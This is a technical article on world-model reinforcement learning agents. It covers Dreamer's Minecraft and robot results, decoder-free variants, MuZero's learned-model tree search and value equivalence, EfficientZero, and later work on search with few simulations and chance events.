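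Dreamer beat PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm, in every group of tasks, and in most groups it matched or beat the best specialised methods. One exception was a benchmark that allows only two hours of play per Atari game. EfficientZero, an agent that searches at decision time, scored highest there, but it restarted levels early, which makes the comparison uncertain. On 30 tasks in DMLab, a set of 3D environments, Dreamer outscored two model-free agents that had ten times as much experience. Dreamer uses more computation to learn from less experience, and PPO ran about ten times faster when the environment was fast enough to keep up.

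The best-known result comes from Minecraft. Every episode starts in a new, randomly generated world and lasts up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes of play. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make a table and a pickaxe, mine stone, smelt iron, make a better pickaxe and then dig deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes. The agent received one point the first time it obtained each of 12 items along this route. It also gained a hundredth of a point for each heart of health it recovered and lost the same amount for each heart it lost.

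All ten Dreamer agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, but none of the agents trained with PPO or two other model-free algorithms did. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues show the first diamond being found after 30 million steps, or 17 days of play, on the paper's accompanying web page, *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*. Each agent trained for about nine days on one graphics processor. OpenAI's earlier system, VPT, needed recordings of human players and about nine days on 720 processors, though it used more realistic controls.

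At the end of training, Dreamer obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, according to the 2023 preprint. Its average score was 9.1, compared with 7.1 for the best of the other agents. Dreamer learned "from scratch" in the sense that it had no human recordings and no sequence of easier lessons, but the 12 rewards guided it towards a diamond. The researchers also let it craft tools with single actions and made blocks break faster. Without the faster blocks, an agent choosing at random among 25 actions would have had to pick the same one about 400 times in a row to break a piece of wood, a probability of about 1 in 10⁵⁶⁰.

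The imagined rollouts in this experiment were very short compared with the task. Minecraft runs at 20 steps a second, so a 15-step rollout covers three quarters of a second, and even the effective horizon of 333 steps is only about 17 seconds. Dreamer therefore cannot have imagined the whole sequence from the first tree to the diamond. It learned from many overlapping fragments, and the critic propagated value from each rewarded item back to the moments before it.

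### Does the agent need to redraw what it sees?

Dreamer spends a lot of its training effort on reconstructing images that the actor never sees. To test whether this was worthwhile, Hafner and colleagues trained one version in which reconstruction errors did not shape the latent state, and another in which errors in predicting rewards and values did not. Across 14 tasks, removing the reconstruction signal hurt performance far more than removing the reward and value signals, which were the only ones most earlier reinforcement learning algorithms had relied on.

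Hafner and colleagues had a similar result with the first version of Dreamer, when a world model trained only to predict rewards wasn't good enough for their tasks. They expected reward prediction to work in principle, given a large and varied set of experience. With less data and rare rewards, the model has too little to learn from. In Minecraft, an agent can earn at most 12 item rewards in 36,000 steps, but every frame contains 12,288 numbers to predict.

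This shows that observations are valuable for training, but not that the model has to reproduce them pixel by pixel. Pixel error is a crude measure of what matters, because a large background contributes far more to it than a small ball, even if the task is to catch the ball. Two experiments from 2026 removed the decoder and gave the model another way to learn from frames.

*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) trained the memory to predict the encoder's summary of the next frame rather than the frame itself. The agent was tested on Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft whose score weights rare achievements more heavily. Dreamer's published score is 14.5%. Without redrawing the frame or a replacement task, the score dropped to 3.2%. With the new prediction task it rose to 16.2%, which across seven runs is not a clear improvement on 14.5%. The new agent also collected less total reward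 than the original, 9.8 against 11.7. Rewards still played some part in training the model, since the score fell from 16.2% to 12.7% when reward errors no longer shaped it.

Morihira and colleagues instead trained the latent state to match the encoder's summary of the current frame. An encoder could achieve this match by producing the same summary for every frame, so their loss also requires the numbers in the summary to vary independently. On standard control and robot-arm tasks, the agent performed about as well as Dreamer. Training took 4.4 hours per million steps, compared with 7.0 for their own implementation of Dreamer and 6.6 for the official one.

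The difference was larger when Morihira and colleagues shrank the objects that mattered to the task. In one task, they shrank the ball that the agent had to catch to a twelfth of its normal size, and in another, they shrank a robot arm's target to a third. Across five such tasks, the agent without a decoder clearly outperformed Dreamer. The researchers did not test it against moving, irrelevant backgrounds, where ignoring most of the picture should help even more.

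## Can recorded experience replace practice in the real environment?

The third version of Dreamer found diamonds within 100 million steps of Minecraft, or about 1,400 hours of play, and made its early mistakes in the game itself. A robot that learned this way could damage itself or its surroundings, and someone would have to reset the scene after each attempt. Learning from recordings avoids both problems. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learns Minecraft only from recordings of people playing it.

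Contractors recorded the 2,541 hours of play for OpenAI's VPT project. The recordings contain the screen at 20 frames a second, key presses, mouse movements, and a log of events such as crafting a tool.

### From video to policy

In the first of three training phases, the world model learns to predict video. One network compresses each frame into a code. During training, it often receives frames with up to 90% of their patches missing and has to fill in the gaps. A larger network then learns to predict the code of the next frame from earlier codes and actions. Both are transformers, the design behind language models. The recurrent design of earlier versions was fast, but Hafner and colleagues abandoned it because it was hard to scale up to varied, detailed video.

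For the second phase, the researchers used the event log to mark where players completed any of 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore or crafting a furnace. Given a task, the network learns to predict the players' next actions and the reward for completing the task. It also continues to train on video prediction, using ordinary play rather than only successes, so that its predictions don't become too optimistic. The part that predicts frames has no access to the task, so only actions can change the predicted future.

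The third phase, imagination training, works much as it did in earlier versions, except that the world model no longer changes. Each rollout starts from a recorded moment, and the reward predictor scores what follows. Earlier versions reinforced an action more strongly the further its return exceeded the critic's estimate. Dreamer 4 uses only whether the return was above or below the estimate, so tasks with large rewards don't dominate training. A penalty also keeps the policy close to what the players did.

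### Restoring a frame in four passes

Dreamer 4 generates each frame's code from pure random noise, as many image generators do. In training, the network learns to recover real codes that have been mixed with noise. During generation, it guesses the clean code on each pass and moves the noisy code towards that guess. With four passes, it moves a quarter of the way, then a third of the remaining distance, then half, and finally all the way. The early guesses only have to set a rough direction, because later passes can revise them.

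Many such models use 64 passes or more, which makes them too slow to practise in. When Hafner and colleagues cut an early version of their model from 64 passes to four, its speed rose from 0.8 to 9.1 frames a second. But its videos became much less realistic, and their distance from real ones on a standard measure rose from 306 to 875. They recovered most of the lost realism by telling the network how large a step to take, and training it so that one large step gives the same result as two steps half its size. This brought the distance down to 329 with four passes.

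Drift is harder to fix. Each generated frame becomes an input for the next, so a small flaw can grow over hundreds of frames. Networks of this kind usually predict the difference between the clean code and the noise. Because that target includes the noise, the network has to output a lot of fine, irregular detail, and small errors in this detail can build up. Dreamer 4's network predicts the clean code instead, which is more regular. The finished model scored 57 on the same measure, a large improvement over the 124 scored by a version with the usual target, though this explanation for the improvement is a hypothesis. Dreamer 4 also adds a little noise to the earlier frames during generation, which makes the model less sensitive to flaws in its own output.

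### Diamonds without practice

Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 one-hour episodes, each starting in a new random world with no items. The agent saw the same screen as a human player and used a mouse and keyboard. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item.

| Item | Imitation from scratch | Imitation, starting from Gemma 3 | Imitation, starting from the world model | After imagination training |
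|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

The vision-language baseline is an agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images. The last two columns show Dreamer 4 before and after imagination training. This training made almost no difference to the easy items, but it raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%. It also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe in successful episodes from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes.

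However, more than half of the improvement over plain imitation came before any imagined practice. An agent trained to imitate from scratch made an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of episodes, while one that had first learned to predict video made one in 16.9%. Learning to predict video evidently gave the network knowledge of the game that also helped it act.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to learn to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone, but it succeeded in only seven of 1,000 test episodes (0.7%). During the test, it also followed a fixed list of tasks, from mining ten logs to crafting an iron pickaxe and finally mining diamonds, so it didn't have to plan their order. DreamerV3's 0.4% success rate isn't directly comparable, because that agent had no recordings or task list but played an easier version of the game.

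To test the simulator separately, Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of the 16 tasks, which included building a wall, digging a pit and riding a boat. In the large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft world model, the player completed five. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures that the player had not built.

Dreamer 4's model generates 21 frames a second on a single graphics processor, fast enough for live play. Its context is about six times as long as in earlier Minecraft models but still covers only the last 9.6 seconds, so a place may look different when the player returns after a minute away. Items in the inventory also sometimes blur or change. Like its predecessor, the agent has to learn the long route to a diamond from short fragments.

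### How many recordings need action labels?

Many videos show people doing things, but very few include a record of their exact movements. Hafner and colleagues trained their model on all 2,541 hours of video but withheld most of the actions. They scored how closely its predictions matched real video, with 0% set by a model trained without actions and 100% by one trained with all of them. With actions for only 100 hours, the model scored 85% on one measure of image similarity and 100% on another. With actions for 10 hours, it scored 53% and 75% on the same measures.

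The model's knowledge of what actions do also carried over to new places. In another test, it received actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscapes and video alone for the game's two other dimensions, a lava-filled underworld and a region of black towers. It still reached 76% and 80% there. Both experiments measured predicted images rather than an agent's success, and the diamond agent had action labels for all its recordings.

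*LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to use unlabelled video, which is to describe actions in words. A robot's command becomes a phrase such as "move 2 left and 4 up", and in ordinary video, a caption of what changes between two frames can serve as the action. A single model can then learn from robots with different controls and from captioned video. It planned better on average than models trained separately for each setting, although most of these tests were simulated. On recordings of a real arm, its action score was slightly lower than those of two of the separately trained models.

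### Planning a robot's next move

With a model learned from recordings, a robot can also skip imagined practice and plan each move as PlaNet did. In this approach, called model-predictive control, the robot carries out only the first move of each plan, looks at the result and plans again. PlaNet searches for a plan with the cross-entropy method, repeatedly sampling candidate plans and refitting bell curves to the best ones.

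Suppose a gripper has to move 7 cm to the right. The planner first samples moves of −6, −1, 3 and 8 cm, and the model predicts that they would leave the gripper 13, 8, 4 and 1 cm from the goal. The planner keeps the two best moves, 3 and 8 cm, and samples the next round around their average, 5.5 cm, with a narrower spread. A few rounds like this should bring the average close to 7 cm.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot planner from Meta. Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the codes of missing parts rather than their pixels. The researchers then kept the encoder fixed and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings. The recordings included failed attempts and had no task or reward labels. The predictor takes the current camera image, the arm's position and an action, and outputs the code of the next image.

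Since the model predicts no rewards, a person specifies the task with a picture of the desired result. The planner scores each action sequence by how far the predicted code ends up from the goal picture's code:

distance = ‖ẑ − z_goal‖₁

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. In one reaching test, the move with the lowest distance pointed in the right direction but was only about half the needed length. Replanning after every move lets the robot correct such errors.

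The researchers tested the planner on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings. For each move, it ran ten rounds of 800 samples, which took 16 seconds. The arm always reached a target position. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It picked up the cup and put it down elsewhere in 80% of trials, and did the same with the box in 65%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, which may partly explain why the success rates were higher for moving an object than for just grasping it. Octo, a policy trained to imitate recorded robots, succeeded in 15% of trials or fewer on all four grasping and moving tasks.

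Researchers in one of the laboratories also ran the planner with Cosmos, a model that generates video. The planner then took four minutes per move, even with a tenth of the samples, and never completed a pick-and-place task. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), a benchmark for world models, likewise found that visual quality alone does not make a model useful for planning.

V-JEPA 2's planner simulated only one move ahead, so it favoured moves that immediately made the scene look more like the goal. This fails when the arm must first move away from the final position to fetch an object. For pick-and-place tasks, the researchers therefore supplied two intermediate pictures, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination. The planner switched between them after a fixed number of moves. The model also had to infer directions from a camera image that often didn't show the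 robot's base, so the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) removed the intermediate pictures and gave the robot only a picture of the final state. Its largest model has 8 billion parameters, compared with about 300 million in V-JEPA 2's predictor. It learned from 6,692 hours of recorded actions by 12 kinds of robot, about a hundred times as much data as V-JEPA 2 used. In tests, a real arm grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted one in 50% and completed a pick-and-place task in 27%. The pick-and-place rate is lower than V-JEPA 2's, but the robot had to find the intermediate steps itself.

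The pattern was different for π0.5, a policy trained by imitation that follows text instructions. It succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place trials but only 5% of grasping trials, and it never lifted the object. Zholus and colleagues suspect that its training recordings contained few instructions to "lift". A planner depends less on which tasks people recorded, because it can combine what it has learned about movement with any goal picture.

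Looking further ahead required training on longer rollouts. Zholus and colleagues first trained their models on two-step rollouts, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones in a simulated task where the arm had to reach around an obstacle. After they lengthened the rollouts to ten steps late in training, performance rose steadily with computing power. However, prediction errors were already close to the lowest level they expect from their current recordings, so they think further progress will need more varied data, not just larger models.

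Some researchers have improved these planners in other ways. *D-JEPA* (2026) adjusted a world model to make it better at choosing between candidate actions. Using the same planner as V-JEPA 2, it raised the success rate on two tasks with a physical arm from 64% to 81%. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) organised predictions around objects and reached 86% on a set of simulated arm tasks, compared with 35% for V-JEPA 2.1, an updated version of Meta's model.

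### Robots that practise in imagination

Imagination training suits robots that can't wait several seconds for each move. *Dream to Remember* (2026) applied it to a real arm, using six hours of recordings of a person moving the arm around by remote control. The researchers trained a world model of the same type as Dreamer's on these recordings, then stopped updating it. Inside this model, they trained an additional component to steer a policy that had already learned seven tasks from 100 demonstrations each. Classifiers trained on the demonstrations judged success.

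The real robot was used only for testing. The original policy had succeeded in 50% to 55% of episodes, and imagined practice raised the success rates on three tasks by 40, 20 and 30 percentage points. With 20 episodes per task, a gain of 20 points is just four extra successes, but all three tasks improved.

In *DayDreamer* (2022), a four-legged robot used the Dreamer algorithm to learn on its own hardware, without recordings or a hand-built simulator. Within an hour, it learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk. Recordings are less useful when falls do little damage and the robot needs only an hour of practice.

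### The consequences of actions nobody tried

In Minecraft, water poured on a pool of lava turns it into obsidian. Suppose nobody in the recordings does this. A model that predicts obsidian and a model that predicts no change would fit the recordings equally well, and another thousand hours of the same kind of play would not show which is right. An agent in the real game could find out by pouring water on lava.

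A policy trained on recordings can still learn behaviour that no one has demonstrated as a whole. If one player digs efficiently and another is good at finding iron, the policy may learn to do both. Combining skills this way may be how Dreamer 4 outperformed the version that only imitated the same players. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), however, learning from fixed data can improve a policy only towards outcomes that the data support.

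The limit matters more as the policy changes. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), another survey, a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits. World-VLA-Loop, a system the survey describes, therefore adds the updated policy's rollouts to the world model's training data. *DexWAC* (2026), a system for dexterous robots, starts its imagined rollouts partly from expert recordings and partly from the policy's own earlier attempts. Both systems partly restore the cycle of acting and retraining that Ha and Schmidhuber proposed.

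Real trials also remain the best test of whether imagined practice has worked. Zholus and colleagues found that a model's errors on unseen recordings were a good guide to how well a robot could plan with it, so measuring those errors could save many trials. But this tests the model only on recorded actions, and a planner may choose others. Even Hafner and colleagues, whose agent never practised in the game, suggest adding a small amount of real experience to correct its errors.

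## How does MuZero search with a model that never predicts what it will see?

The robot planners described so far sampled candidate actions at random and kept the best ones. This works for a short reaching movement, but a Go player has up to 362 choices on each turn. That allows up to about 47 million ways to play the next three moves, very few of them sensible. Game programs therefore use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures and explores the promising branches most.

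DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with this kind of search. A neural network suggested moves and judged positions, but AlphaZero relied on the exact rules to work out the position after each move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019; published in *Nature* in 2020) introduced MuZero, which has to learn all of this from experience.

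MuZero receives a list of the legal moves in the real position but not in imagined ones. Its network soon learns to give illegal moves almost no probability, because they never occur in the games it trains on. The search can also run past the end of a game. Training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the model should keep predicting the same result.

### Three functions

MuZero's model consists of three neural networks. The first, the representation function h, encodes recent observations as a latent state:

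s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next latent state:

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

The prediction function f takes any latent state and outputs a policy prior p, which is a first guess at good actions, and a value v:

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The superscript k counts imagined steps, so s⁰ describes the present and s³ describes the situation three actions later. In Atari games, h receives the last 32 frames and the accompanying actions. In chess, it receives the last 100 positions, because some draws depend on repeated positions or on how long ago a pawn moved. After this encoding, the search works only with latent states. MuZero has no decoder, so it can't turn an imagined state back into a board or a screen.

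### One simulation, step by step

The search tree starts with a single node, the latent state of the current situation. Each possible action from a node is a branch, and for each branch MuZero stores its prior probability P, visit count N, and average return so far Q. Each simulation adds one node to the tree in four steps.

The first step is selection. Starting from the root, the search follows the branch with the highest score until it reaches an action it has not yet tried. The score is

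Q + cP√(total visits) / (1 + N)

where the total counts visits to all the branches at that node. The first term favours actions that have done well. The second favours actions that the network considers likely but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as N grows.

Suppose a node has two actions and nine visits so far, and c is 1.25. Action A has a Q of 0.5, a prior of 0.7 and eight visits. Action B has a Q of 0.4, a prior of 0.3 and one visit. Their scores are

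A: 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.7 × 3/9 ≈ 0.79

B: 0.4 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 3/2 ≈ 0.96

The search explores B next, even though A has the better average and the better prior, because a single visit gives little information about B. In the full rule, c grows with the number of visits, but only from 1.25 to about 1.29 after 800 visits.

In the second step, expansion, the dynamics function predicts the reward and latent state that follow the untried action, and the search adds that state to the tree. In the third, evaluation, the prediction function gives the new state a value and a policy prior. MuZero uses this value estimate instead of playing random moves to the end of the game, as older forms of Monte Carlo tree search often did. Each simulation therefore needs at most one call each to the dynamics and prediction functions.

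The fourth step is backup. The search adds up the discounted predicted rewards along the path and the discounted value of the new state, then includes the result in the average of every branch it followed. If the simulation through B returns 0.2, B's average falls from 0.4 to 0.3. With ten visits in total, B now scores about 0.70 and A about 0.81, so the next simulation goes to A.

Each score is the sum of a value, Q, and a term based on probabilities, which only makes sense if the two are of similar size. An Atari return can reach the thousands, so MuZero rescales Q to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the current tree.

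### From visit counts to better guesses

After the last simulation, MuZero chooses its real action according to how often the search visited each branch from the root. If the search in the example stopped after ten visits, A would have eight and B two, giving probabilities of 80% and 20%. Visit counts are steadier than averages, since a branch with one lucky simulation can have a high Q but not a high count. In Atari, MuZero follows these proportions early in training, so it tries a variety of actions. Later it squares the counts first, giving 64 to 4, or a 94% chance of choosing A. By the end of training it uses the fourth power, which raises that chance to 99.6%.

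The visit counts are also the training target for the policy prior. The network had given A a probability of 70%, and training now moves this towards 80%. The next search starts from a better guess, so it can search good lines more deeply, and its visit counts give the network a better target. AlphaZero learned the same way, but MuZero has to learn its model at the same time.

To train all three networks together, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes the first situation, and runs the model forward for five steps using the actions that the agent actually took. The loss adds up three kinds of error at the starting point and after each step:

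L = Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)]

The first term compares the predicted reward r with the observed reward u. The second compares the predicted value v with a target z. In board games, z is the final result. In Atari, it is the next ten observed rewards plus the search's estimate of the rewards after that, all discounted. The third term compares the policy prior p with π, the share of visits each action received in the search at that step. A small penalty discourages large network weights.

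MuZero's loss doesn't measure how well the model predicts later observations. The model receives the first situation and is then trained to predict only rewards, values and policies, whereas Dreamer's loss includes the error in reconstructing each frame. If someone scrambled the numbers in every latent state in a fixed, reversible way and adjusted the networks to match, MuZero's predictions and all three errors would stay the same. The latent state therefore doesn't have to look like a board or match the encoding of the position that actually came next. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can invent "the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". The model can also ignore a moving background if it never affects the score.

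### What a model has to get right

Value equivalence makes this idea precise. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the Bellman operator, the calculation that planners repeat to work out values. For a policy π and a function v that gives every state a number, it is

(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, a) + γv(s′)]

The symbol E means the average over the actions a that the policy might choose and the next states s′ that might follow. A learned model has its own version, T̃_π, which uses predicted rewards and next states. The model is value equivalent to the environment, with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if

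T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱

For example, suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 4 or a state worth 0, while the model always predicts a third state worth 2. The model predicts the wrong state, but both calculations give an average of 2. Now add a second function to 𝒱 that values the three states at 9, 0 and 2. The true average under this function is 4.5, but the model gives 2, so the model no longer qualifies. Each added policy or function can rule out more models. Grimm and colleagues proved that if Π and 𝒱 contain all possible policies and functions, only a perfect model remains.

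In experiments, value-equivalent models helped most when they were too small to represent everything. In a small maze, a catching game and a pole-balancing task, they led to better policies than models of the same limited capacity trained to predict the next state.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to choose functions. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if it gives each of them its true value in every state. Even when the set contains every policy, many models can meet this condition, and a policy that is optimal in any of those models is also optimal in the real environment. One such model of a four-room maze contained many diagonal moves that the real maze doesn't allow, but its errors balanced out, so it gave the right value for every policy.

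The guarantee depends on which policies the set contains. In the earlier fork example, the safe path has a return of 1 and the risky path a return of 2.025. Suppose a model gets the safe path right but predicts a return of 0 for the risky one. It is properly value equivalent for a policy that always takes the safe path, because that policy never uses the wrong part of the model. But it gives the wrong value for a policy that takes the risky path, and an agent that plans with it will miss the better path. Errors can also cancel out. If two actions have true values of 2 and 0, a model that values both at 1 is correct for a policy that picks between them at random, but wrong for a policy that always picks the first.

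Grimm and colleagues showed that planning in a model yields an optimal policy if the model correctly evaluates all deterministic policies, those that always choose the same action in a given state. The model may still misjudge some policies that act at random. If it misjudges even one deterministic policy, the guarantee can fail, because that policy might be the only optimal one.

MuZero falls well short of this condition. Grimm and colleagues proved that reducing a simplified version of its loss limits the model's error for the policy the agent currently follows, given an assumption about how its value errors are spread. The proof doesn't cover other policies, but a search is useful only if it considers actions the current policy would not take. They therefore stored past versions of the policy and trained the model to predict their values too, which improved the median score across 57 Atari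 games by a small but significant amount. They note that training on old recordings, as some versions of MuZero do, may give some of the same benefit.

### Results in board games and Atari

In the three board games, MuZero ran 800 simulations per move, which took about a tenth of a second. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, even though it used a smaller network at each node of the tree. For each game, it needed 1,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate games and 16 more for training.

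Atari was a harder test for planning, because no earlier agent with a learned model had come close to the best model-free agents there. MuZero ran 50 simulations per decision and made one decision every four frames. On the usual scale for Atari results, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score, MuZero had a median of 2,041% and a mean of 4,999% across 57 games. R2D2, the best model-free agent at the time, had a median of 1,921% and a mean of 4,025%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games.

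Despite these averages, MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where rewards are rare. A model of this kind has almost nothing to learn from if the agent never finds a reward.

MuZero needed 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of play. A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, used 200 million frames, about 39 days. It repeated the search on old recordings with its latest networks, which produced better training targets without new play. Its median score was 731%, compared with 431% for the best model-free agent with the same amount of experience.

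MuZero's Atari results don't show how much of its skill comes from searching before each move. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) matched those results with an agent that learned a model but acted directly from its policy network.

### Learning from two hours of play

EfficientZero made three changes to MuZero so that it could learn from much less experience. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that MuZero did poorly with only two hours of play per game. Rewards were often rare, and the value and policy targets were unreliable early in training, so the model had too little to learn from.

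EfficientZero's most important change to the model brought observations back into training. It encodes the actual next frame and trains the dynamics function to predict a matching latent state, which gives the model hundreds of numbers to predict at each step instead of a few. There is still no decoder, but the latent state can no longer take any form that predicts rewards, values and policies. The first Dreamer also did badly when its world model learned only from rewards, so value equivalence seems to be a better description of what a planner needs than of how to learn it from little data.

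The second change is to predict the total reward over several steps, which is all the search needs, rather than the reward in each frame. In the table-tennis game Pong, a player who stands still will clearly miss the ball, but it is hard to predict in exactly which frame the point will be lost. A model that predicts each frame's reward separately may put the loss in the wrong frame or count it twice. The third change corrects for old recordings, whose rewards came from an earlier and usually worse policy. EfficientZero starts from the recorded rewards but uses its current model to estimate the value of what follows.

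With two hours of play per game, EfficientZero had a median score of 109% of human performance and a mean of 194%. It was the first agent whose median score exceeded human performance with so little play. DQN, an early model-free agent, had reached a median of 96% and a mean of 220% with 500 times as much data. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) raised the median to 129% and the mean to 243% with fewer simulations per decision.

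### Searching with very few simulations

Visit counts become a poor guide when there are more possible actions than simulations. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which three actions have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the policy prior gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An agent that follows the prior gets 0.2 on average. If the agent instead has two simulations and uses them on the two most likely actions, it finds that both have a value of 0, picks one of them and gets 0, which is worse than following the prior without searching.

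Gumbel MuZero chooses which actions to try at random, in proportion to the prior and without repeats. To do this, it adds a random number g, drawn from a distribution named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, to the logarithm of each action's probability, and keeps the actions with the highest totals. It then runs simulations to estimate each kept action's value q, and picks the action with the highest

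g + log P + σ(q)

where σ is any function that increases with q.

Without the last term, the action with the highest total is a random draw from the prior. Adding σ(q) can change the choice only if the new action has a higher value than the old one. If the value estimates are correct, the agent therefore does at least as well on average as the prior alone. In the example, the search tries two actions, and the third action is one of them about 49% of the time. If the formula weights the values heavily enough, the average reward rises from 0.2 to about 0.49.

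When it has more simulations, Gumbel MuZero spreads them over several rounds and drops the weaker half of the actions after each round. With 200 simulations and 16 actions, it tries each action about three times in the first round and each of the two remaining actions about 25 times in the last. *MiniZero* (2023) explains that the search tries too few actions for visit counts to serve as a training target, so Gumbel MuZero calculates the target from the estimated values instead. For actions it hasn't tried, it uses an estimate of the policy's average value, so they look neither better nor worse than expected.

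Danihelka and colleagues tested the method with as few as two simulations per move. It learned much better than MuZero when simulations were scarce and matched it in Go, chess and Atari when they were plentiful. Searching well with few simulations also matters outside games. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) uses a Gumbel search to find exact solutions to optimisation problems in which the number of choices at each step can be large compared with the number of simulations.

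### Dice and other chance events

MuZero's dynamics function predicts a single next state for each action. This is enough for chess but not for backgammon, where a player sees the dice before choosing a move. In a simpler game, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and gives a reward of 1 if the agent names the side correctly. The agent can always win by naming the side it sees. A model that merges heads and tails into one average state may predict a reward of 0.5 for each answer, which is the correct average if the agent always gives that answer. A search using this model would then value the game at 0.5 instead of 1.

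Stochastic MuZero, introduced in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022), splits each step in two. The model first predicts an "afterstate", the situation after the agent's action but before any random event. It then predicts probabilities for a set of chance codes, each standing for one kind of outcome and leading to its own next state. During a simulation, the search picks the agent's actions by their scores but samples chance codes according to their probabilities, so it can plan a different reply to each outcome.

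He (2022), writing for the technology site Synced, reports that Stochastic MuZero clearly beat MuZero in environments with chance events. The tests included backgammon and the number puzzle 2048. Stochastic MuZero also matched or exceeded earlier methods that had a perfect simulator of the game, and it remained strong in Go, where chance plays no part.

### From board games to humanoids

A robot's joint can turn by any amount, so a planner can't list every possible action. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which draws a small set of actions from the policy and searches only among those. Much of the recent work on MuZero builds on that idea and on EfficientZero. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) trained a single agent on many simulated humanoid tasks at once. The agent had 16 million parameters and learned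 from less experience than a competing agent with a billion.

In November 2026, *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* identified a problem with this approach. Agents of this kind usually draw candidate actions from a bell curve and train the curve to make the winning candidate more likely. If pushing harder is better, the highest candidate wins. The highest of eight random draws lies more than one standard deviation above the average about three times in four. When it does, training widens the curve as well as moving its centre towards the winner. In the experiments, the curves stayed wide and the simulated robots moved jerkily.

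The method divides each joint's range into 31 settings and learns a probability for each one. Twenty joints would have more than 10²⁹ combinations of settings, so the policy treats the joints separately and the search tests only eight complete actions at a time. After 16 simulations, it shifts the probabilities towards the best candidate, draws new candidates and searches once more. A version that used bell curves, with the same number of candidates, simulations and rounds, scored about 140 to 150 points lower on each of three humanoid tasks, where the maximum is 1,000. The new agent also outperformed the billion-parameter agent on average across 14 harder tasks for a humanoid with hands, but did worse at crawling, sitting and balancing. Neither finer settings nor extra rounds of search consistently improved results, and the method has not yet run on a real robot.

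## How much of these agents' skill comes from the rollouts?

MuZero uses tree search to choose actions during training, to produce the targets its policy network learns from, and to choose actions after training. A high score doesn't show which of these uses matters. Muesli matched MuZero's Atari results while acting directly from its policy network, so search after training may matter little, at least in those games. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) compared all three uses by switching them off in different combinations.

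### Switching off the search

Three of the eight tasks were the Atari games Hero and Ms. Pacman, and Minipacman, a simplified maze game. Three more involved simulated bodies: a cheetah that has to run, a humanoid that has to stand up, and Acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum that has to swing upright and balance. The last two were Go on a small 9 × 9 board and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets.

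In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% that of full MuZero. Each figure is the median across the eight tasks. When the search did not set the training targets, the agent still used its model to look one step ahead, so the first row represents learning that is almost model-free.

| Search sets training targets | Search picks actions in training | Search picks actions in tests | Median score |
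|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

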